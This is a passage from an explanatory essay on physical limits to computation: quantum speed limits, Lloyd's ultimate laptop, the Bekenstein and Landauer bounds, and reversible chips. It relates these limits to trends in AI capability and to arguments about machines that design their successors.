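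A new technology can also take over when an old one reaches its limit. The airspeed record rose over three or four generations of engines before it stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. Modis argued that such a sequence as a whole follows a larger S-curve. It probably does, but we still need to know how high that curve goes.

The same dispute has arisen over AI. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the best models' horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models and found that its steepest point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

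Their S-curve fits those figures much more closely than METR's exponential does. However, it has an extra number to adjust, the height of the ceiling, and the two fitting methods minimised different kinds of error, so the comparison proves little. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that data alone cannot rule out either curve and that continued exponential growth is plausible. The title of the conference version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, makes a stronger claim.

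They also offer an explanation that treats ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for the training that teaches it to reason step by step. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. If AI ability grows this way, progress would stall without another breakthrough as large as reasoning. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it makes the ceiling depend on inventions that nobody has made yet.

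Astral Codex Ten reports that the next model released after the analysis was well above the forecast S-curve. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's updated figures, put recent growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once a newer kind of training took up a large share of spending on computing.

Astral Codex Ten recommends that people who know nothing about what drives a trend assume it will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. Under this rule, the chance that a seven-year-old trend survives another t years is 7/(7 + t), so it has a 22% chance of ending within two years and an even chance of lasting at least seven more. Knowing where the limits are would allow a much better forecast.

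### Would people reach the same ceiling anyway?

Hawkins also assumed that human engineers would eventually get as far as self-designing computers, and only a little later.

Suppose human engineers are on the slowing trend, where each doubling takes 25% longer than the last. After a century, their computers are about 25,000 times faster than today's, which is only 2.4% of the millionfold ceiling, and they need another 243 years to reach it. If self-improving machines are on the accelerating trend, they reach the ceiling in under five years, 338 years before the engineers. Hawkins's phrase "a bit faster" understates that gap. It would be fairer if people could keep up one doubling a year and machines took half a year for each, because the difference would then be ten years.

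People might also never reach the ceiling on their own. Chalmers mentions the possibility that humans can create intelligence only up to their own level, though he doubts it. Hawkins could not rely on it either, since he expected people to build machines more intelligent than themselves. But the limit on the intelligence people can create might be slightly above their own level. They might be able to build a machine that is a better designer than they are, but not the machines it goes on to design. Then machines would reach speeds that human engineers never could, and Hawkins's premise would be false.

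The premise would be true by definition if we counted everything that a human-built machine builds as built by humans. But it would then no longer be an objection to Good, who argued that people would build the first such machine and that this machine would build the rest.

The ceiling argument would work without this premise if the ceiling were low enough. If only three doublings were left, even an accelerating machine would end up just eight times as fast as today's, which leaves little room for runaway growth. Neither Hawkins nor Chalmers estimated how many doublings are left.

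## How fast does physics let matter compute?

Physics limits how many more times computing speed can double, but that limit is far off. Quantum mechanics would allow a kilogram of matter to compute about 10<sup>31</sup> times as fast as a leading AI chip of 2026, which is 103 doublings. Nobody could build that machine. A more modest estimate, which assumes the computer's atoms stay intact, still leaves about 67 doublings.

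### Bremermann's limit

Hans Bremermann, a mathematician and biophysicist, proposed one of the first such limits in 1962. *Modified Planck units* (2017) gives it as Mc<sup>2</sup>/ħ, the maximum number of bits per second that a processor of mass M can handle, or roughly 10<sup>50</sup> for each kilogram. Mc<sup>2</sup> is the energy contained in the mass, and ħ is Planck's constant h (6.6 × 10<sup>−34</sup> joule-seconds) divided by 2π.

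Bremermann's derivation was loose. According to the review *Quantum speed limits* (2017), he combined the speed of light, the uncertainty principle for energy and time, and Claude Shannon's theory of how much information a noisy channel can carry. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein soon objected that the noise energy in Shannon's theory differs from quantum uncertainty in energy.

*Modified Planck units* raises another doubt about the figure of 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second, but it would be serious only if the kilogram did one operation at a time. Each operation would then take 10<sup>−50</sup> seconds, far less than the Planck time, about 5 × 10<sup>−44</sup> seconds, at which known physics stops being reliable. A kilogram contains something like 10<sup>25</sup> atoms, and if they all work at once, each operation can take 10<sup>−25</sup> seconds.

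### The Margolus–Levitin theorem

A better foundation came in 1998, when Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, asked how quickly a physical system can change into a fully distinguishable state, meaning one that a suitable measurement can always tell apart from the first. Flipping a bit from 0 to 1 is a change of this kind. They proved that a system whose average energy is E above its ground state, the lowest energy it can have, needs at least

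t = h/4E.

The proof is short:

1. Any quantum state is a combination of parts with definite energies E<sub>n</sub>. Let p<sub>n</sub> be the probability of finding energy E<sub>n</sub>, and count energy from the ground state.
2. Each part oscillates at a frequency proportional to its energy. The overlap between the state at the start and the state at time t is S = Σ p<sub>n</sub> e<sup>−2πiE<sub>n</sub>t/h</sup>. It begins at 1 and reaches 0 when the two states are fully distinguishable.
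3. For every x of at least 0, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Setting x = 2πE<sub>n</sub>t/h and averaging over the parts gives Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S, where Re S and Im S are the real and imaginary parts of S.
4. When S is 0, both of its parts are 0, so 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h. Hence t is at least h/4E.

One joule therefore allows at most 6 × 10<sup>33</sup> flips per second. A system can reach this rate by alternating between two states, but this does little computation. Margolus and Levitin found that the maximum rate for a long cycle of different states is half as high, about 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> changes per second per joule.

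An older theorem, which Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm published in 1945, uses the spread in a system's energy instead of the average. The review *100±Δt Years of Quantum Uncertainty* (2026) points out that the spread can be arbitrarily large even when the average energy is finite, so the minimum time this theorem gives can be arbitrarily close to zero. Only the newer theorem sets a maximum speed for a fixed amount of energy.

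*Observing crossover between quantum speed limits* (2021) reports an experiment in which a single atom, held in a trap made of light, obeyed both theorems. Under some conditions the Mandelstam–Tamm limit was the stricter one throughout, and under others the Margolus–Levitin limit became stricter at later times.

Later work has mostly sharpened the theorem. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies the rare systems that can reach the limit exactly. A state that gives some probability to every possible configuration of the system never can. Thermal noise produces such states, so a real machine should always fall short of the limit. *A Margolus-Levitin speed limit for observables* (2026) extends the theorem to the average values of measurable quantities. *How fast can a quantum gate be?* (2026) looks for exact limits on gates, the basic operations of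 a quantum computer, which have to work for every input. *Energy Inference of Black-Box Quantum Computers Using Quantum Speed Limit* (2025) applies the theorem in reverse, using a quantum computer's speed to infer how much energy it puts into its gates without looking inside.

### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd used the theorem to calculate the speed of an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Suppose the laptop divides its energy among many logic gates. A gate with energy E<sub>1</sub> can do at most 4E<sub>1</sub>/h operations per second, a gate with energy E<sub>2</sub> at most 4E<sub>2</sub>/h, and so on. The maximum total is 4E/h, where E is the laptop's total energy, whether a few gates work fast or many work slowly.

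One kilogram contains mc<sup>2</sup> = 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules. If all of that energy went into logic, the laptop would do 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second. This is close to Bremermann's number, so that number was about right despite its derivation.

Nvidia rates Rubin, its leading AI chip of 2026, at about 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second on four-bit numbers. Each of these arithmetic operations takes many flips of single bits. If it takes a thousand, which is a rough but generous guess, Rubin does 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> elementary operations per second, and the ultimate laptop is 10<sup>31</sup> times as fast. The hardware around one chip might weigh one kilogram or ten, but that difference is negligible next to a factor of 10<sup>31</sup>.

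The gap exists because nearly all the energy in an ordinary computer is in the mass of its particles, where it isn't used for computing, and because transistors use the energy they do get inefficiently. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, estimate that a modern transistor spends about 10<sup>−16</sup> joules on a logical operation. By the Margolus–Levitin theorem, that much energy would allow 6 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, but a transistor performs only a few billion because each operation has to move a great many electrons. Some small quantum computers already flip their bits as fast as the theorem allows for the energy involved, and are slow only because that energy is tiny.

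The theorem is a piece of mathematics that holds wherever quantum mechanics does. The laptop's speed needs three further assumptions:

1. Each operation takes some part of the computer to a fully distinguishable state.
2. All of the computer's mass can become energy that drives its gates.
3. The computer can control this energy completely.

The second and third are why nobody could build the laptop. To use all its memory as well, it would have to be a gas of radiation at about 600 million degrees. Lloyd compares this to a thermonuclear explosion or "a little piece of the Big Bang", and says packaging alone makes the limit hard to reach.

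Even if something could contain the explosion, errors would be a problem, because correcting one means getting rid of a random bit, which releases heat. Lloyd calculated how fast the laptop's surface could radiate these bits away and found that the laptop could tolerate at most one error in ten billion operations. At that rate, a box the size of a milk carton would take in and give off 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, slightly more than the Sun's entire output.

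His estimate for ordinary matter is more useful. A kilogram contains about 10<sup>25</sup> atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit, and the electromagnetic forces between nuclei and electrons performed the logic operations, each bit could change about 10<sup>15</sup> times per second. The total is 10<sup>40</sup> operations per second, which is 67 doublings above Rubin.

This is still not a practical design. With the same error rate of one in ten billion, the kilogram would give off about three gigawatts of heat at room temperature, as much power as three large nuclear reactors produce, so it would need to be far more reliable or far slower. Getting data in and out is also hard. Lloyd calculated that reading and rewriting 10<sup>23</sup> bits one after another would take about 10,000 years at a trillion bits per second.

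With one doubling every two years, 67 doublings would take 134 years. The accelerating machine in the earlier example would take just under five years, and the slowing one would take 12 million. Physics allows all three, and Lloyd called Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature."

### Does energy alone limit speed?

Lloyd's first assumption doesn't hold for every quantum computer. In an ordinary computer, every operation that changes a bit produces a fully distinguishable state, but *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a quantum computer that can run any number of gates while passing through only about three such states.

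Jordan's computer has a counter that acts as its clock, recording how many gates it has applied. The counter is in a superposition of many neighbouring values, like a wave spread out along a line. The wave drifts forward, and as it passes each position the computer applies the corresponding gate. Jordan adds long stretches of positions where the computer does nothing before the first gate and after the last, so that the whole wave starts before any gate has been applied and ends after all of them have.

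If the program has G gates, the wave is roughly G positions wide. When it moves forward one position, it still overlaps almost completely with its previous position, so the state of the computer hardly changes. The state becomes fully distinguishable from the earlier one only after the wave has moved its own width, and by then the computer has applied about G gates. The Margolus–Levitin theorem still holds, but it limits the number of fully distinguishable states, not the number of gates. The ratio of computing speed to energy grows in proportion to G, with no maximum.

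Jordan therefore refutes the claim that energy alone limits computing speed, but he does not show that computers can be infinitely fast. If the forces between the computer's parts have a fixed strength, then as G grows, his best design runs at the same speed on less and less energy. Increasing its speed without limit on a fixed amount of energy would require forces that also grow without limit. Nobody had shown whether some other design could avoid this requirement, or whether such a delicate wave could survive noise.

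A limit returns if we assume a maximum density of quantum bits and a maximum signal speed, because two neighbouring bits cannot interact faster than a signal can travel between them. If each atom holds one bit and atoms are about 2 × 10<sup>−10</sup> metres apart, light takes about 7 × 10<sup>−19</sup> seconds to travel between neighbours. This allows roughly 10<sup>18</sup> operations per atom per second, or 10<sup>43</sup> for a kilogram. This limit does not depend on energy and is a thousand times Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter. Jordan's loophole therefore raises the limit for a machine made of atoms by at most about ten doublings.

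*Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit* (Sinitsyn, 2017) gives a smaller example of the same loophole. A single quantum bit can solve a certain problem faster than the limit allows for classical hardware, because it processes information in states that are not fully distinguishable.

According to *Quantum Frequential Computing* (Woods, 2024), the rate at which a computer can apply gates one after another grows only as the square root of its power if the system controlling the gates behaves classically, but almost in proportion to the power if that system is quantum. With a hundred times more power, the first computer would run ten times faster and the second nearly a hundred times faster. The data and the program could remain classical. The paper proves that such machines can exist in theory, but its model has no error correction, so the result is of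 little use for predicting what anyone could build. It does suggest that today's way of controlling gates makes serial computation slower than the available power would allow.

### How much can matter store?

A computer also needs memory, and the best-known limit on that is the Bekenstein bound. Jacob Bekenstein was trying to protect the second law of thermodynamics, by which total entropy never decreases. The entropy of an object measures how much information it would take to specify its exact microscopic state. If someone dropped a box with a lot of entropy and very little energy into a black hole, the box's entropy would vanish from view while the black hole barely grew, and the total would fall. Bekenstein concluded that such boxes cannot exist. An object with energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most

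2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits.

The Bekenstein bound for one kilogram in a one-litre sphere is about 1.6 × 10<sup>42</sup> bits. Lloyd estimated his laptop's memory at only 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> bits, by calculating the maximum entropy of a kilogram of radiation in that volume. Known matter reaches the bound only by collapsing into a black hole.

Whether the bound is a theorem depends on how entropy and energy are defined. *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) notes that the simplest definitions lead to violations. In quantum field theory, even empty space has infinite entropy, so physicists have to compare an object with the vacuum. Horacio Casini found definitions that make this comparison and allow a proof. Roberto Longo later proved another version, which *Relative entropy for λφ<sup>4</sup> in the Rindler wedge* (2026) derives much more simply in a special case.

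The popular claim that the Bekenstein bound limits every kind of information is less well supported. Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, call it "folklore rather than established fact." They tested it for a sender who can use all of space and an accelerating receiver who sees only part of it, with the signal obscured by radiation that the acceleration causes. Ordinary bits and quantum bits obeyed the bound, but "zero-bits", a weaker quantum resource useful for checking whether states match, exceeded it without limit as the number of particle types increased.

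Hayden and Wang found that the bound also applies to zero-bits when the sender's space and energy are restricted like the receiver's. A computer has to write and read its memory within the same limited space, so the exception for unrestricted senders probably doesn't let it store more information.

### Bigger computers think in parallel

Throughput can grow with the amount of matter in a computer, but serial speed cannot, because signals have to cross the machine. The ultimate laptop is about ten centimetres across, and light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross it. In that time, each of its bits could flip about ten billion times. If every step had to wait for a signal from the other side, the bits would be idle almost all the time. To use its full throughput, the laptop has to work on many separate parts of a problem at once.

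Making a computer bigger widens this gap. Doubling every dimension while using the same material gives it eight times the throughput, but a signal takes twice as long to cross it. A computer the size of the Earth, built from Lloyd's ordinary matter, would do about 6 × 10<sup>64</sup> operations per second, but it could complete fewer than 24 steps per second if each step required a signal from one side to the other.

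The same trade-off applies to fast minds. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres per second, so light could cross a space the size of a brain three million times as quickly. The speed of light therefore allows Vinge's humanlike mind that runs a million times faster than ours, provided it is about as small as a brain. In a machine the size of a building 100 metres long, light could cross from end to end only about 4,500 times as often as nerve signals cross a brain. The building could hold many small minds that each run a million times faster than ours, but a single mind that needed the whole building for every thought could not run that fast.

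This means adding hardware helps self-improvement most when the research can be split into parallel tasks, such as testing thousands of chip designs at once, and much less when each experiment depends on the result of the one before.

Shrinking the computer makes it more serial. At the extreme, Lloyd imagined compressing the kilogram into a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10<sup>−27</sup> metres. Its throughput would not change, but its memory would fall to about 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> bits, and a signal could travel around it in less time than an average bit takes to flip. It would evaporate in about 10<sup>−19</sup> seconds, after some 10<sup>32</sup> operations.

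This calculation assumes that a black hole's radiation carries away the information that fell in, and a full account needs a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists don't have. Reilly and Lloyd are more pessimistic about using a black hole as a computer. A black hole performs far more operations in its lifetime than it has bits to store errors in, so a one-kilogram hole could tolerate only about one error in 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations. Reading the answer might also require decoding radiation that is scrambled as thoroughly as a well-encrypted message.

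### Getting more time from relativity

Relativity offers a way to shorten the wait for a computation without making the computer faster. Someone could leave a computer at home, fly away at close to the speed of light, and return to find that it has been running for a thousand years while only one year has passed on board. In some solutions of Einstein's equations, the computer even has infinite time to run while the user waits for a finite time, which would allow infinite computing before a definite date.

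Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, argue that quantum effects prevent it. In flat space, the user has to accelerate to gain time, and an accelerating observer sees empty space glow with heat, an effect that physicists call Unruh radiation. Someone who can survive temperatures up to T can therefore accelerate only so hard. If the user waits for a time τ and the computer runs for α times as long, then

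ln α ≤ πkTτ/ħ,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Borsten and Kim find similar limits in several kinds of curved space.

The limit is finite, which rules out a mathematical singularity, but it is hardly restrictive. At room temperature, it would let the user multiply the time advantage by 2.7 every eight femtoseconds (8 × 10<sup>−15</sup> seconds) while accelerating at several sextillion times Earth's gravity. Lack of fuel would stop any real traveller much sooner. The general argument relies on unproven conjectures about quantum gravity, especially for memory, and leaves out users who travel as pure information at the speed of light.

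### The whole universe

Lloyd later asked how much computing all the matter within reach could have done since the Big Bang. His calculation goes like this:

1. Light has had time t, about 10<sup>10</sup> years, to travel, so the region that can have affected us has a volume of roughly (ct)<sup>3</sup>.
2. Matter has an average density ρ of about 10<sup>−27</sup> kilograms per cubic metre, so the region contains energy of about ρc<sup>2</sup> × (ct)<sup>3</sup>.
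3. Dividing by ħ gives the maximum number of operations per second, ignoring small factors.
4. Multiplying by t gives the total, ρc<sup>5</sup>t<sup>4</sup>/ħ, or about 10<sup>120</sup> operations.

Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* estimates that the universe could hold about 10<sup>90</sup> bits if all its matter turned into radiation. Including gravity raises this to about 10<sup>120</sup> bits, but that figure depends on the holographic principle, an unproven idea that a region's surface area limits the information it can hold. The estimate for the number of operations relies on the same assumptions as the ultimate laptop, applied on a larger scale, and on a simplified history of the universe.

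For comparison, Lloyd estimated in 2002 that all the computers people had ever built had done no more than about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> elementary operations. A million Rubin chips would now do that many in less than a week.

The maximum rate for all this matter is fewer than 300 doublings above the speed of a single Rubin chip. At one doubling a year, growth would therefore take less than 300 years to reach the light-speed limit that Sandberg described.

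## How little energy can a computation use?

A computer has to release heat when it erases information, and this limits computing far sooner than quantum mechanics does. The best AI chips of 2026 use very roughly 60,000 times the minimum energy per operation that this limit sets, so efficiency could double about 16 more times, compared with the 67 doublings of speed left by Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter. A computer that erased almost nothing could use less energy than this minimum, but the first test chips built this way save only about a third of the energy.

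### Why erasing a bit releases heat

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, published the limit in 1961. It follows from the second law of thermodynamics:

1. A memory holds one bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. With two equally likely states, its entropy is k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant.
2. Erasing the bit means resetting the memory to 0 whatever it held before. It then has only one possible state, so its entropy is zero.
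3. Total entropy cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
4. Surroundings at temperature T gain that much entropy by absorbing heat of kT ln 2.

At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, the Landauer limit, kT ln 2, is 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per bit erased. One joule, roughly the energy needed to lift a small apple by a metre, is enough to erase at most 3.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits.

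The reset must release heat because it has to work on either value, and so loses the information about which value the bit had. If a machine has a record that the bit is 1, it can flip the bit to 0 without losing information, which leaves the entropy unchanged and need not release any heat.

Ordinary chips constantly lose information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), most processors discard up to one bit per gate every clock cycle.

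Some physicists and philosophers have doubted Landauer's principle, partly because of its role in an older puzzle. James Clerk Maxwell imagined a demon that sorts fast molecules from slow ones, creating a temperature difference without doing any work. Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's, answered that the demon must eventually erase its records, and that the heat this releases cancels the gain. Critics such as the philosopher John Norton object that Bennett assumes the second law, which his answer is supposed to defend. The objection is fair for the demon but hardly matters for computers, because anyone who could erase bits with less energy than the principle requires could also build an engine that runs on the heat of the room.

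### Testing the limit

Nobody tested the principle directly until 2012, when Antoine Bérut and colleagues erased a bit stored in the position of a glass bead. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes the method in full. The bead was two micrometres wide and floated in water. A laser switching rapidly between two points about a micrometre apart created two traps separated by an energy barrier. The bead represented 0 in the left trap and 1 in the right. To erase the bit, the researchers dimmed the laser until the barrier fell from over 8 kT to 2.2 kT, pushed the bead to the left by moving the water past it, and raised the barrier again.

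They calculated the heat from the bead's path and the force on it. The heat varied a lot between erasures because water molecules kept jostling the bead, and some erasures released less heat than the limit or even absorbed heat. But the average over a few hundred runs fell towards a minimum as the erasures got slower. The fitted minimum was 0.72 kT, compared with Landauer's prediction of 0.69 kT.

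Because the barrier was low, the bead sometimes ended up in the wrong trap, so Bérut and colleagues averaged only the successful runs. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, avoided this problem with a barrier of 13 kT. Their trap was partly virtual. A camera located a fluorescent particle every 10 milliseconds, and a computer set voltages that pushed the particle as a real pair of traps would have. They extrapolated to very slow cycles and found that complete erasure took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT.

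They also ran a control in which they lowered and raised the barrier in the same way but didn't push the particle to either side. The particle could end up in either trap, so nothing was erased, and the energy used fell to 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. This is the best evidence that the energy is needed for erasure and not for handling the particle.

Magnets are closer to real computer memory. In *Experimental test of Landauer's principle in single-bit operations on nanomagnetic memory bits*, Hong, Lambson and colleagues (2016) reset an array of magnets, each less than 100 nanometres wide. One magnetic field removed the barrier between "up" and "down", and a second pushed every magnet into the same state. The average energy loss per magnet was 4.2 ± 0.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules over all runs, but 6.1 ± 1.4 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules in five trials at room temperature, about twice the limit. Hong and colleagues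 attribute most of the excess to magnets slightly out of line with the fields. Their result confirms the limit's order of magnitude but not its exact value.

None of these figures includes the energy used by the equipment. Bérut's laser delivered at least 0.15 joules in ten seconds, about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> times the Landauer limit. The experiments confirm the limit, but they don't show that anyone can build a useful memory that runs near it.

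The limit of kT ln 2 applies to a memory whose two states are alike. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes a test with two unequal traps, in which erasing a bit could take less work than that. If the particle ends in the roomier trap, the entropy of the memory falls by less than k ln 2, so the second law requires less heat to be released.

### The cost of erasing quickly

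A memory reaches the Landauer limit only if the erasure is very slow. For an erasure that takes a time τ, the average work is usually about

W = kT (ln 2 + B/τ),

where B depends on the memory and on how one erases it. *Finite-time Landauer principle* (2020) shows how to calculate the minimum work for a given erasure time and shape of trap. For Bérut's bead, B was about 8 seconds, so a five-second erasure cost more than three times the limit, and getting within 10% of the limit would have taken about two minutes.

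The bead is slow because it has to move through water. In another paper titled *Information and thermodynamics*, Dago, Pereda and colleagues (2021) used a tiny vibrating beam in air, which creates much less friction. Slow erasures matched the limit to within 1%, and erasures of about 100 milliseconds used only 10% more energy than the limit.

However, fast erasure heats a low-friction memory. *Dynamics of information erasure and extension of Landauer's bound to fast processes* (2021) attributes the extra energy that fast erasure needs to friction in memories like the bead and to heating in memories like the beam. A beam that barely interacts with the air loses heat slowly, so it warms up during the erasure, and erasing a warmer memory takes more work.

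Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, trained a neural network on a simulation of a similar beam to find efficient ways of erasing the bit, then tried them on the real beam. For slow erasures the formula held. For erasures faster than about two milliseconds, the time the beam takes to settle, the minimum work rose from kT ln 2 to kT, an increase of 44%, plus additional work that still grew as 1/τ. For an erasure of about one millisecond, the network's method needed about a quarter as much work as the simple one. Barros and colleagues can't say whether it was the best possible method.

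These times are very long for a processor, which may switch a billion times per second. But B shrinks as the memory's settling time shrinks, so a smaller and faster memory takes little extra energy to erase quickly. A chip that ran near the Landauer limit at a billion cycles per second would need memories that settle in much less than a billionth of a second.

### How far are AI chips from the limit?

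Landauer's limit is about erasures, so converting it into FLOP/J requires an assumption about how many bits a chip erases per operation. If that number is N, then

maximum FLOP/J = 1 / (N kT ln 2).

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how many transistors must switch for one operation on four-bit numbers. A circuit that multiplies two such numbers needs about 300 transistors. Perhaps a tenth of them switch each time, so the minimum is 30. Control circuits and other overheads could raise the number that switch to 3,000. If each switch erases one bit, N lies between 30 and 3,000, with a middle value of about 300.

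For comparison, Nvidia says that a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips can do 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> four-bit operations per second. This comes to 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/J, counting the power of the whole site.

The table shows how the gap depends on N. The top row describes a chip that throws away only the two four-bit inputs, eight bits in total. The last column assumes that efficiency keeps improving by about 40% a year, the recent rate for AI hardware according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

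| Bits erased per operation | Limit at 300 K (FLOP/J) | Limit divided by Rubin's efficiency | Doublings left | Years left at 40% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 2 million | 21 | 43 |
| 30 | 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 600,000 | 19 | 39 |
| 300 | 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 60,000 | 16 | 33 |
| 3,000 | 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 6,000 | 13 | 26 |

The assumption changes the gap by a factor of several hundred, but changes the date for reaching the limit by less than twenty years. Sandberg's earlier date, 2048, was based on efficiency doubling every 1.57 years, but doubling now takes about two years. Using 16-bit numbers hardly changes the result. Rubin does about a twelfth as many 16-bit operations per joule, but each one needs perhaps 16 times as many switches, so the middle estimate of the gap is about 45,000.

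A real chip also needs reliable bits. If an energy barrier of height E separates 0 from 1, the chance that thermal noise carries a bit over it on any one attempt is roughly e<sup>−E/kT</sup>. A barrier of kT ln 2 would fail on about half of attempts. Reducing the chance to one in 10<sup>20</sup> requires a barrier of about 46 kT, which is 66 times the Landauer limit.

An ordinary transistor turns all the energy of that barrier into heat each time it switches. For such transistors, the gap in the middle row is therefore about 900 (ten doublings) rather than 60,000. Ho and colleagues put the ceiling for present technology even lower because wires also use energy. But Jun and colleagues erased a bit behind a barrier of 13 kT using only about 0.7 kT, so Landauer's principle does not require a memory to turn its barrier's energy into heat.

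Either way, this limit is much lower than the ones from quantum mechanics. Once a machine that erases bits has gone through its 10 to 20 doublings of efficiency, it needs more power to do more operations per second. If every operation in Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would release 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> watts, about 170 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A computer could approach his figure only if it erased almost no bits.

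### Computing without erasing

Landauer considered such a computer and gave up on it. As Quanta Magazine (2025) recounts, he thought it would have to keep a record of every operation, and these records would soon fill its memory. In 1973 Bennett found a way to remove the records without erasing them:

1. Start with the input, some blank memory for working and a blank space for the answer.
2. Run the computation forward, storing every intermediate result instead of overwriting it.
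3. Copy the answer into the blank space. This loses nothing, because the original is still there.
4. Run the computation backward, undoing each step in turn, until the working memory is blank again.

Only the input and the answer remain, and the computer can use the same working memory for its next task.

The computer must be able to undo every step, which rules out the AND gate. The Toffoli gate does the same job reversibly. It takes three bits, a, b and c, leaves a and b unchanged, and flips c if a and b are both 1. If c starts at 0, it ends up as "a AND b". Different inputs always produce different outputs, and applying the gate a second time restores c to its original value.

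For example, suppose a computer has to check whether four bits are all 1. One Toffoli gate combines the first two bits into a working bit x, another combines the last two into y, and a third combines x and y into the answer. Repeating the first two gates then resets x and y to 0. This takes five gates instead of three, but it doesn't erase any bits.

Reversible logic makes heat avoidable in principle, but the circuit must also recover its energy. An ordinary chip represents a 1 by connecting a wire to a fixed voltage V. If the wire has capacitance C, this draws CV<sup>2</sup> of energy, half of which becomes heat immediately. The other half becomes heat when the chip later connects the wire to ground.

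A reversible chip instead raises the voltage gradually over a time t. If the wire's resistance is R, the loss is about (RC/t)CV<sup>2</sup>. When t is 100 times RC, charging wastes 1% of CV<sup>2</sup> instead of 50%. The chip then lowers the voltage just as gradually, and the energy flows back into a resonator, an electrical version of a pendulum, which supplies the next cycle. To recover the energy this way, the chip must still have a record of whether the wire was charged, which reversible logic preserves.

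Small circuits can lose far less energy than kT ln 2 when they don't erase information. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment that showed this by moving charge gently through a resistor. *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* gives a loss of 0.01 kT for a reversible operation on a bit with an energy of 30 kT.

### What reversible computing costs

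The main drawback is lower speed. Hannah Earley, the chief technology officer of the reversible-computing company Vaire, told FirstPrinciples that halving a chip's clock speed cuts its energy use by a factor of four. She must mean its power, since the chip also does half as many operations per second. The energy per operation therefore halves, as the formula for gradual charging predicts. Two of these slowed chips do as much work as one chip at full speed and use half the power.

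Repeating the same trade until the energy per operation falls a thousandfold means running each chip a thousand times slower and using a thousand times as many chips to keep the same throughput. Serial speed falls to a thousandth. Transistors also leak a little current all the time, so below some speed a chip wastes more energy through leakage than it saves by charging slowly. Reversible computing, like adding hardware, therefore helps mainly with research that can run in parallel.

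Reversible computation also needs more memory. In Bennett's original method, a computation of a million steps fills the memory with a million records. He later showed how to save memory by doing more steps. The computer can divide the task into a thousand stages of a thousand steps, save a copy of its state after each stage, and clear that stage's records by running it backward. When it has the answer, it clears the saved states in the same way. This method needs room for only a thousand records and a thousand saved states, but it takes about four million steps.

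In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Sandberg points out that even a reversible computer produces some heat, because it has to erase accidentally flipped bits and prepare blank memory before using it for the first time. Preparing memory produces heat only once for each bit, but correcting errors produces heat for as long as the machine runs. If one operation in ten billion goes wrong and each correction erases 100 bits, the minimum heat per operation averages a hundred-millionth of the Landauer limit. A more reliable machine would have a lower minimum.

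The computer must also erase old answers eventually, but an answer can contain far fewer bits than the number of operations needed to produce it. A language model might do 10<sup>12</sup> operations to choose the next piece of text from a list of about 130,000, a choice that takes only 17 bits to record. In principle, then, there is no useful minimum for the energy per operation, although nobody knows how to build a large computer that takes much advantage of this.

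### The first reversible chips

Vaire was founded in London in 2021. In May 2025, Kahn reported in *Startup working on 'reversible computing' chip for AI* that Vaire's initial tests had shown energy savings of 50%. In August 2025, the company's test chip, Ice River, used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*.

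Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that the chip handled data at 500 million cycles per second and had an "energy-recovery factor" of 1.77 for a set of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, a circuit that adds numbers. If the factor is the energy an ordinary circuit would use divided by the energy this one used, the savings are 44% and 29%. The adder's 29% agrees with the 30% in Science News and is more relevant to computation, because the capacitors only store charge.

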